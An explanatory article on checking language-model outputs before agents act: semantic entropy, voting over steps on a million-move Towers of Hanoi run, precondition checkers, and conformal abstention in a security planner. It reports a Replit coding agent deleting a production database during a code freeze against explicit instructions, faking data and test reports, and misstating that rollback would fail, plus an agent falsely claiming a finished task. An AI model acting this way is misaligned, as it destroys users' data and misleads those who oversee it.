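# Checking what a language model asserts before an agent acts on it

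## Confabulation in a model that acts

A language model is a program that generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In a chat window the output is only text, and a person decides what to do with it. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools by a surrounding program, the harness, so that its output can change files, records or accounts. On each turn the model proposes an action, and the harness executes it and returns the result as input for the next turn. An action can be a read, which only looks at the environment, such as listing a folder or querying a database, or a *write*, which changes it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, describes a write tool as one that "creates, modifies, cancels, or otherwise changes state".

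A *confabulation* is a fluent, specific statement that the model's evidence does not support. Someone reading a chat may catch it, but an agent may pass it to a tool, as an account number for instance, and the tool may run before anyone reads it. Engineers have therefore begun to check the model's output before the agent acts on it. How well a check works depends a good deal on whether the model repeats the same error when it is run again.

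### Arbitrary and systematic errors

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use the word confabulation more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024). They reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical. An order number that comes out as 48213 on one run and 50977 on the next is the same kind of error.

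Arbitrary errors scatter, and that makes them detectable without any knowledge of the right answer. The method of Farquhar and colleagues samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, where two answers share a group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups,

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If ten samples all carry one meaning, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly over five meanings, it is log 5, or about 1.61. A cruder measure is the *agreement score*, the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer or action, which would be 1.0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen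 correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so that 0.5 is a coin toss.) The price is computation: OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford group behind the work, puts it at roughly ten times that of a plain answer.

A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training data makes a *systematic* error, giving the same wrong answer in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a different mechanism from confabulation, with a similar symptom. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a release from the University of Oxford (2024). An invented detail can also be systematic, as when a model fills an empty field with the same plausible number on every run. That number is still a confabulation in the broad sense,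 because no evidence supports it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated its meaning. They tested nine models of between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are expected, because semantic entropy looks for disagreement between samples and the self-consistent errors were selected for agreement. The trend with size is more worrying. If it holds, larger models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will pass an agreement test. The models date from 2024 and the task was answering questions, so the trend may not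 carry over to current agents and their tool calls.

Tan and colleagues also found that self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Checking with a second model can therefore catch some of these errors, but for many of the facts an agent needs, looking them up is more direct.

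### Four points where an error can enter

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund a kettle that arrived cracked, but doesn't give an order number. The agent has one tool that lists a customer's orders and another that issues a refund for a given order number. It skips the first tool, calls the second with order number 48213, and tells the customer the money is on its way.

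Between the customer's message and the agent's reply, an error can enter when the agent reads the state of the environment, when it chooses an action, when it fills in the tool call and when it reports the result. (The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) cuts the ground differently, into errors of reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication.)

In the kettle case, the agent failed to read the state. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines agent hallucinations as actions unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observations. The refund was unfaithful to the history, because no earlier step produced the number. An agent can also read the state and misinterpret the result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent at Siemens that was asked about quality problems at a factory's bonding station. It queried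 the database for a station named BOND-1, but the station's real identifier was S4. The query returned zero rows, which the agent took to mean that there had been no failures. No step returned an error message, and the agent's summary called the station's quality excellent in a week when the station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line.

Choosing an action is separate from having the facts. An agent whose record holds no order number should look one up or ask, and its error is choosing to refund. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, isolated this choice with a calendar task. Each request needed a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees, but some requests left fields out or gave them in unusable form, such as "Jack's usual slot". A small IBM model that chose in a single call between scheduling and asking often treated such a phrase as if it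 gave a start time. When all four fields were missing or unusable, it completed 10% of runs. Sun then had one step judge whether every field was usable, and a fixed rule scheduled the event only if they all were. This version completed every run. The test is small, with ten runs per scenario, but it shows that the same model can fail or succeed depending on whether something makes it stop. Declining to act, usually to gather evidence or ask a person, is called *abstention*.

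A model can invent the arguments of a tool call. Chethan found that Qwen3-32B fabricated 43% of the identifiers in 72 calls with free-text parameters. Restricting the parameters to identifiers from the plant's own configuration brought the figure to zero. The restriction almost guarantees this result, but the agent may still pick the wrong station from the list. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of coding agents and found that 43.9% contained calls that assumed something untrue of the environment. Most of these calls named a file, path, module or symbol that did not exist.

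When an agent invents an order number, the refund tool returns an error if no such order exists, and little harm follows. If the order does exist, a stranger gets the money. Shan and colleagues define a call as invalid if any condition it assumes is false in the current environment. Checking that the order exists would stop the invented number in the first case but not in the second. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents that call tools, instead counts an argument as hallucinated unless a grader can trace it to a user message or a tool output. That test catches the stranger's order. It would miss a number that the agent had looked up properly but that belonged to a different order by the same customer. *EVA-Bench* also checks where an argument came from, and counts a fabricated argument to a write tool as a failure even when the call succeeds, because the wrong value has then reached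 the records.

The *work report* comes last. It is the message in which an agent tells its user what it did. An agent may report a refund even though the refund tool returned an error or nothing. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files into a shared hub. Without documentation for the file service, the model tried the wrong part of the service's interface, got null responses, and claimed to have completed the task. With the documentation in its prompt, it used the right commands and listed the hub's contents before finishing. A check on tool calls does not cover false reports, which take many other forms as well.

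### Where a gate can stand

A *gate* is a component between the model and its tools that allows a proposed action, refuses it or sends it back. It naturally goes after the model has filled in the tool call and before the harness executes it, when every argument is visible and the action hasn't changed anything yet.

Gates differ in how much they check. The one in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) rejects any call to a tool the agent does not have and any call whose arguments do not fit the tool's declared signature. This gate needs only the list of tools. An invented order number in the right format would pass, because the signature describes only the format.

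StateMirror, a system that Shan and colleagues built for coding agents, compares the agent's proposed command with the environment. It first converts the command into a common form and reads the source of any Python script the command would run. From the command and the code, it extracts preconditions, such as that a path exists or that a module exports a given name. It tests each precondition with read-only checks on the live system and, if one is false, sends the agent a warning that names the mismatch. If a check is inconclusive, StateMirror lets the action through.

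In a test on 2,508 expert-labelled actions, 94% of those StateMirror flagged were invalid. Its F1 score, which combines this precision with the share of invalid actions caught, was 0.817. These figures imply that it caught about 72% of the invalid actions, so its *false acceptance rate*, the share of invalid actions it let through, was about 28%. Checks took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no model calls. In a live trial on 79 tasks, StateMirror cut running time by 15.8% without lowering the number of tasks solved.

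A system that checks only writes can miss errors that begin with a read. In the BOND-1 case, the agent's false conclusion came from a read, and any write based on it could have had valid arguments. A system can instead check intermediate results as they arise. An intermediate result is a *converged state* if the system accepts it because repeated samples from the model agree on it, and a *verified state* if the system accepts it because evidence from outside the model confirms it. If the support agent generates the order number ten times and nine samples read 48213, the number has an agreement score of 0.9 and may count as converged. If the shop's database lists 48213 as this customer's order for a kettle, the number is verified.

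Convergence removes arbitrary errors but not systematic ones. Verification can remove both, but only if the evidence bears on the right question. A lookup confirming that order 48213 exists does not confirm that the customer placed it, just as an empty query result did not confirm that the bonding station was sound. Even with a well-placed gate, some error, called *residual error*, remains in the action or the final report.

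### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent takes many steps. If a task needs every step to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes 10 steps about 90% of the time but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Completing 100 steps about 90% of the time requires 99.9% accuracy per step. Voting over repeated samples at each step can raise accuracy if the errors are arbitrary and so vary between samples.

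Real runs can go better or worse than this formula predicts. In the data of Shan and colleagues, about 70% of the failures they traced ended in a successful retry, after a median of three steps. In the other 30%, the agent never retried the failed command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. Pysklo and colleagues found that looking up the correct value predicted a higher score in eight of nine models, while repeating the same call predicted failure. The steps are also not independent. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) points out that errors can compound when later decisions depend on an earlier false estimate of the state. And a retry cannot undo a write that has already gone through, such as a refund to the wrong person.

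The best-known case of a destructive write by an agent is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On July 17, according to posts quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreporting a unit test. The agent then deleted a live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a code freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent's instructions, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered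 the data by hand. Most of the public record consists of Lemkin's posts and the agent's own messages. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results is also raw model output, and is poor evidence of the cause. The deletion itself is not in dispute. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases.

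## Voting on every step of a million-step task

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Language models that write out all the moves in a single response usually succeed with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate drops to zero.

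*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an error-free solution to the twenty-disk puzzle using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that gets about two moves in a thousand wrong. The system, MAKER, from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, accepts a move only when repeated samples agree on it. The samples therefore converged on every position along the way, but the system did not verify any of them. Agreement alone was enough to complete this long task, though the puzzle's regularity helped a lot.

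### One call per move

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of all twenty disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER copies into the next prompt. No call receives any other history.

A model that solves the puzzle in one long response has to read its own output, and errors become more likely as that output grows. When the team used one call per move, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks.

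Splitting a task this way can lose information between calls. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, call this loss the handoff tax. In their model, splitting helps once the errors it avoids by shortening the context outweigh the tax. For reconciling a ledger, they calculated a break-even point of ten steps, and the split system did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 steps. Towers of Hanoi is close to ideal in this respect, because three short lists of numbers hold everything the next call needs.

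The split also prevents MAKER from recovering from an error. If it accepts one wrong position, every later call starts from that position, and no call has the history needed to detect the error. A run of a million moves therefore needs an error rate well below one in a million per move. The best model the team tested had an error rate of about one in 550 on a single sample.

### Sampling until one answer leads by k

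For each move, MAKER draws samples until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. Two samples count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Suppose that only two answers ever come up, the correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, and so the probability that the correct answer wins is

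pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

There is no known closed formula for more than two candidates. Meyerson and colleagues treat two candidates as the worst case, because wrong votes do less damage when they are spread over several answers.

If p is 0.99, the odds in favour of the correct answer are 99 to 1 on a single vote and 99ᵏ to 1 with a lead of k. These odds give the following results over the 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle.

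| Lead (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

Sampling until one answer leads by k votes takes about k / (2p − 1) samples on average, which is only 4.1 samples per move for k = 4.

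The table also shows why k can stay small on very long tasks. Requiring a lead of one more vote makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long at the same risk. The required k therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a task a thousand times longer than this one, k = 5 would still give about a 90% chance of finishing without an error. The total number of calls for s steps grows in proportion to s ln s, which is slightly faster than the number of steps.

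Asking for several moves per call raises the cost per move. If one call covers m moves, the whole answer is correct with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the most common wrong answer differs from the correct one in a single move, which gives it probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The odds between the two are still p to 1 − p, so the same k works. But together they make up only pᵐ⁻¹ of the samples, and the other answers rarely match one another, so the cost per move rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99 and a fixed k, calls of ten moves cost about 9% more per move than calls of one. Calls of a hundred cost 2.7 times as much, and calls of a thousand about 23,000 times as much.

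### Throwing away overlong and malformed answers

Before counting the samples, MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) or breaks the required format, and draws another. Many systems instead repair a malformed answer, since the model has already done the work and the intended answer is often clear. Meyerson and colleagues suspected that a response with a formatting error was also more likely to contain a wrong move.

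Their data on response length support the idea. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long response, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the procedure should have left exactly one, and kept repeating itself until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas the shortest responses used 256.

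Long responses were rare, so dropping them hardly changed the average error rate. The filter had more effect on errors that repeat across votes on the same move. If errors were randomly distributed across moves, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often with a generous length limit and a parser that repaired formatting, and the strict filter reduced the number.

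The strict parser also enforced a rule of the puzzle by rejecting any position that did not contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. Ordinary code can check this without knowing the right move. Most wrong answers in other tasks will be harder to detect. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), which examines how small models do when ordinary code takes over part of the work, reports a test in which every output was well formed but 13 were wrong.

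### The run and its cost

Before the full run, the team measured error rates on a random subset of moves, giving each model a correct starting position. They used these rates to calculate the k that would give a 95% chance of a run without errors, and the cost of that run. The table shows five of the models tested in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

| Model | Wrong moves per 1,000 | k needed | Projected cost |
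|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8 | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 2.2 | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 35.8 | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 183.9 | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 357.1 | 29 | $41,900 |

gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest option because its tokens cost so little, even though it made sixteen times as many errors as gpt-4.1-mini. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini because its service was more reliable, which matters over millions of calls. Haiku 4.5 costs more than either and did far worse here, so general ability is a poor guide to p on a particular kind of step.

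With an error rate of 0.22% and k = 3, the formula gives about a 99% chance of success. The run used at least three samples for every move, the first at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). All 1,048,575 moves were correct. The first three votes settled the great majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each round after that, though move 10,241 took 18 votes.

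### What the prompt supplied

Every prompt gave the model the complete method for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model had to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve disk 1. These two rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks and allow exactly one move at each step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could follow them perfectly. They chose the puzzle to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Cognizant's announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), also describes MAKER as executing a known plan.

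In a preliminary experiment, the team had gpt-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into smaller ones by itself, voting on how to split each problem as well as on the answers. Accuracy rose with k until the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication, however, has one right answer and well-known ways of dividing it up. Some steps cannot be divided at all. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, the task of naming an unlabelled shape stayed whole, and accuracy on it ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest.

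The prompt also contained every fact the model needed. An agent that has to refund a kettle without an order number cannot recover the number by sampling more answers, because the number is not in its input.

Voting by exact match works only if correct answers are identical. There are many ways to write a correct program, and if the correct samples split among them, a wrong answer can get the most votes. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of reasoning with several agents, found that voting over five samples added only 2.0 percentage points on a programming benchmark and 0.5 on a benchmark of function calls. A developer can reduce the problem by grouping answers that have the same effect, but the grouping can also be wrong.

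### Steps where the wrong answer is likelier

The formula assumes that the votes on a move are independent and that every move has the same p. Separate samples from the same prompt are independent, at least if the service handles each call separately, but the assumption of a constant p is weaker. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance of error on every move, or that it always fails on one move in a hundred and never on the rest. Voting with k = 4 would almost certainly remove the errors in the first case, but it would remove none of the 10,486 errors in the second, because every vote on those moves would be for the same wrong answer.

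Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves to look for repeated errors, and found no move that went wrong both times. That is good evidence against widespread repetition, but each run contained only about 22 errors. A single move that the model consistently got wrong would have ruined the full million-move run, and the sample had only about a 1% chance of including any particular move.

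Move 10,241 came closest to being such a case. The correct move was to shift disk 2 from the third peg to the second. In the wrong samples, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg. Some samples listed disk 13 at the bottom of the pile and others at the top, so the wrong votes split between two answers. Both positions contained every disk exactly once and passed the parser. A few more lines of code to check that no disk lay on a smaller one would have rejected both.

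When p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the correct answer less likely to win. At p = 0.4, it wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% with a lead of three and under 2% with a lead of ten. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove the general version for plurality voting. As votes accumulate, the probability of failure on a question approaches 0 if the correct answer is the model's most common one, and 1 if it is not.

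They tested this on 13 open models with up to 30 samples per question. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4% of the time. Plurality voting closed almost none of that gap, in line with the theory. However, the prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning, and voting can help more when models reason first. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, cites earlier work in which models reasoned before answering single questions and voting raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points.

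Voting can also do worse than a single sample. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, *DIANOIA* reports 56.7% with voting and 70.0% without, a difference of only four problems out of 30. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a much larger drop. When GPT-OSS 20B checked mathematical solutions step by step after the researchers had altered them, majority voting lowered its score on one measure from 76.3% to 32.0%. The model usually applied a wrong rule, and voting discarded the occasional answers that didn't follow it.

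*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar combination of small steps and voting for business use, gives a bound on the damage. If the errors of different samples have correlation ρ, the error rate after voting is at most

(1 − ρ)e + ρq,

where q is the error rate of one sample and e is the rate that voting would reach with independent errors. More votes shrink e but do nothing to ρq. For gpt-4.1-mini on the twenty-disk puzzle, a correlation of just 1% would allow about 23 wrong moves, whatever the value of k. To guarantee a 95% chance of a faultless run from this bound, ρ would have to stay below about one in 45,000.

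Sampling from different models should lower the correlation. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, which might also lower it. MAKER did neither, and its low temperature kept the samples very similar.

### A puzzle of 195 moves

Checkers Jumping starts with a row of n red checkers and n blue ones, separated by an empty cell. The two colours have to change places by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a winning strategy in the prompt and used MAKER's method, in which each call proposes one move and a move is accepted once it leads by three votes. The model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13.

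The distribution of errors explains this, rather than the number of moves, which is over five thousand times higher for Towers of Hanoi. On Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini never had an error rate above 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. It usually chose a legal move and then wrote down the new board incorrectly, typically by dropping one checker from a long block of the same colour. Towers of Hanoi positions don't have this problem because every disk has its own number.

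Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without MAKER's filter, and doubted that the filter would catch errors the model makes with confidence. But a board with a missing checker is too short, so a parser that counted the pieces, as MAKER's counted the disks, would reject it. The correct answer could then win even if only a minority of the original samples contained it, though they did not test this. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) offers some support from models that solve visual puzzles by generating video. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the researchers used the game's rules, without needing the solution, to discard samples with illegal pushes before voting. They solved 84.7% of levels, compared with 79.2% for a single full-length video.

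Pushkin and Abbé propose a system called LEAD that looks ahead instead. It first samples the next move several times and accepts the answer if all samples agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move among the remaining sequences until one answer leads by three. The model often gets a move right in the middle of a longer sequence even if it gets the same move wrong when that move comes first.

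With LEAD, o4-mini solved all runs at n = 11, 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13. At n = 13 it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. Unanimous errors still get past the first stage. Two other models made them so often on the largest puzzles that the researchers had to raise the number of initial samples to 70 to make at least one dissenting vote likely. Different models also struggled with different moves, much as Tan and colleagues found with questions of fact. This is another reason to mix models.

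It also matters whether the vote covers the values carried from step to step. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a fixed-length code, through a chain of 196 tool calls. One copy of the model directed the work and carried four numbers from call to call. Other copies did the arithmetic, and a majority vote over three samples decided the result of each operation. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic errors. The remaining failures came overwhelmingly from the directing copy, which passed on a wrong number without any vote, and those runs still failed when all the arithmetic was corrected. MAKER avoids this weakness because each vote covers the new position as well as the move.

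Voting only at the end of a run comes too late to correct many errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* took the majority answer from several complete runs of tool-using agents and gained at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action had often determined how the rest of the run went.

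## Holding back when candidate actions disagree: an incident response planner

After a cyberattack, a security team might stop the intruder by unplugging a server, blocking an address or changing a firewall rule, and could word each instruction in many ways, so voting by exact match would rarely work. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a planner for such cases. It compares the model's predictions of how long recovery would take after each proposed action, rather than the actions themselves. If the predictions disagree, the planner abstains and seeks outside evidence, whereas MAKER keeps sampling until one answer wins.

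In one incident from their test, a Windows XP server has caught the CryptoDefense ransomware and is contacting a machine that the attacker controls. The reference plan has six actions:

1. Disconnect the server and block the attacker's address.
2. Search the network traffic for other infected machines.
3. Copy the server's disk as evidence.
4. Wipe the disk.
5. Upgrade all servers to a supported operating system.
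6. Restore the data from a backup.

The order matters, since wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the evidence.

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task, assuming the best choices are made afterwards. Examples include patching a vulnerability that does not exist and shutting down a healthy machine that has nothing to do with the attack. Only the first is also a confabulation, because the machine is real. The planner's gate is meant to keep both kinds of action out of the plan, which then goes to a human operator.

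### From predictions to a consistency score

At each step, the model reads a description of the system, the logs, the state of the recovery and the actions taken so far, and proposes N candidate actions. For each candidate i, it then predicts Tᵢ, the time that would remain after that action, counted in further actions. The planner computes the consistency of the set,

λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²),

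where T̄ is the mean of the predictions and β controls how quickly the score falls as they spread out. The sum divided by N is the variance, so λ is 1 when all predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. If λ is above a threshold, the planner takes the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains.

The team used three candidate actions, with β = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. A few sets of predictions show how strict these settings are.

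| Predicted time remaining | Variance | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5.5 | 0.056 | 0.95 | act |
| 5, 5, 6 | 0.222 | 0.82 | abstain |
| 5, 5, 4 | 0.222 | 0.82 | abstain |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.667 | 0.55 | abstain |
| 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 1 | act |

The planner acts only if the variance of the predictions is below about 0.117, so whole-number predictions must all be identical. Hammar and colleagues use 10, 12 and 11 to illustrate a case where the model predicts that all three actions will work, but the planner would not act because the variance is above their own threshold.

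The score also doesn't distinguish a candidate that looks better than the others from one that looks worse. With predictions of 5, 5 and 4, the planner abstains because the third action looks better than the others. With 8, 8 and 8, it acts, even if 8 actions already remained before the step and none of the candidates would help. The consistency function doesn't compare each prediction with the number of actions remaining before the step. That comparison would show when no candidate helps, and it would follow the team's own definition of a hallucinated action.

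When the planner abstains, it gathers feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback can come from an expert or from trying the action in a digital twin, a virtual replica of the network. The planner adds the result to the prompt, and the model generates a new set of candidates. Improving a model's output by adding material to the prompt, without retraining, is called in-context learning. The cycle repeats until a set passes, although the team suggests that an operator step in if this takes more than a few rounds.

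Feedback therefore brings in outside evidence, but the gate still accepts only a converged state, even when a digital twin has just shown that a particular action works.

### Calibrating the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error limits from the ranking of past cases. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates from which the planner would have picked a wrong action without a gate, and confirmed each error by hand. They then computed each set's consistency and looked at how the values were distributed.

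Let κ be the largest fraction of wrong actions that the gate may accept. With n calibration sets sorted from least to most consistent, the threshold is the consistency value at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 100 and κ = 0.05, the product is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest value.

Suppose the model proposes a new set from which the planner would pick a wrong action. If this set comes from the same distribution as the 100 calibration sets, its consistency is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The gate accepts the action only if the set's consistency is higher than the 96th-lowest calibration value, which leaves the top five places. The probability of accepting the wrong action is therefore 5/101, or 4.95%. For a limit of 5%, the team chose a threshold of 0.9.

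The argument uses only ranks, so it works for any consistency function. A bad function makes the gate less useful but no less safe. For example, if systematic errors had made the predictions agree perfectly in five of the 100 calibration sets, the 96th value would have been 1, and the planner would never have acted.

A limit of 5% requires at least 19 wrong cases, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999, and someone has to check each of them. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. For about nine out of ten sets of 100, the true rate will lie between about 2% and 9%.

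New incidents must also resemble the calibration incidents, but an attacker may use a technique that appeared in none of them. Feedback also changes the prompt, so a wrong action in the third round may look more consistent than one in the first. Repeated attempts add to the risk even if nothing else changes. If the model proposed a wrong action in every round, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass within ten rounds about 40% of the time.

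### What the 5% refers to

The calibration limits the false acceptance rate:

P(the gate accepts | the proposed action is wrong) ≤ κ.

Hammar and colleagues describe this as a bound on the hallucination probability, which a reader could easily mistake for a 5% limit on the share of executed actions that are wrong. That share also depends on how often the model proposes wrong actions and how many of the good ones the gate accepts. Suppose a gate accepts 5% of wrong actions and half of good ones.

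| Per 1,000 proposals | 30% are wrong | 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions accepted | 15 of 300 | 40 of 800 |
| Good actions accepted | 350 of 700 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of executed actions that are wrong | 4% | 29% |

The gate is ten times as likely to accept a good action as a wrong one, so it divides the odds of an error by ten, from 3:7 to 3:70 in the first case and from 4:1 to 4:10 in the second. In the second case, where the model is usually wrong, 29% of the executed actions are still errors. Rejecting more good actions raises the share of errors. If the gate accepted only 10% of good actions, 18% of the executed actions in the first case would be wrong, instead of 4%. A gate that accepted 5% of all actions at random would also satisfy the bound, but it would leave the share of errors unchanged.

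Other conformal methods limit other quantities. Hammar and colleagues build on *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), which gives a method for deciding when a model should answer "I don't know". According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that method limits the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. In the table, this probability is 1.5% in the first case and 4% in the second. It can be low simply because the model seldom answers.

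Xu and colleagues instead estimate how often an accepted answer is correct. They calibrate on a mixture of right and wrong answers, then use Bayes' rule to multiply the share of correct answers that the gate accepts by the model's accuracy and divide by the share of all answers it accepts. For the first case in the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.365, or 96%. Their formula treats the accuracy observed in the calibration data as the true accuracy, so with little data the result is closer to an estimate than a guarantee. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers their method accepted were correct, the best result among the methods they compared.

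*Conformal Alignment* (2024) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong. This is probably the most useful of the three for an operator. According to *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025), the underlying technique tests a pool of candidates together and decides which to keep. That suits a batch of finished reports better than a planner, which has to settle on one action before it can propose the next.

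### The test on 25 incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets, which include ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and multi-stage break-ins. The datasets had no response plans, so the team wrote reference plans from the recorded details of each attack. The planner ran on DeepSeek-R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned for incident response. The baselines were Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

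The planner needed 12.02 actions on average to recover from an incident, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best baseline. Without abstention, the rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The planner abstained and asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, but about half of these requests (1.13) were unnecessary because the plan was already sound.

The drop from 6% to 2% is smaller than expected from the calibration. Suppose 6% of proposed actions are wrong. If the gate accepts 5% of those and at least half of the good ones, under 1% of the executed actions should be wrong. The gate may have rejected most good actions, or it may have accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones on the new incidents. With so few wrong actions, chance could also explain part of the gap.

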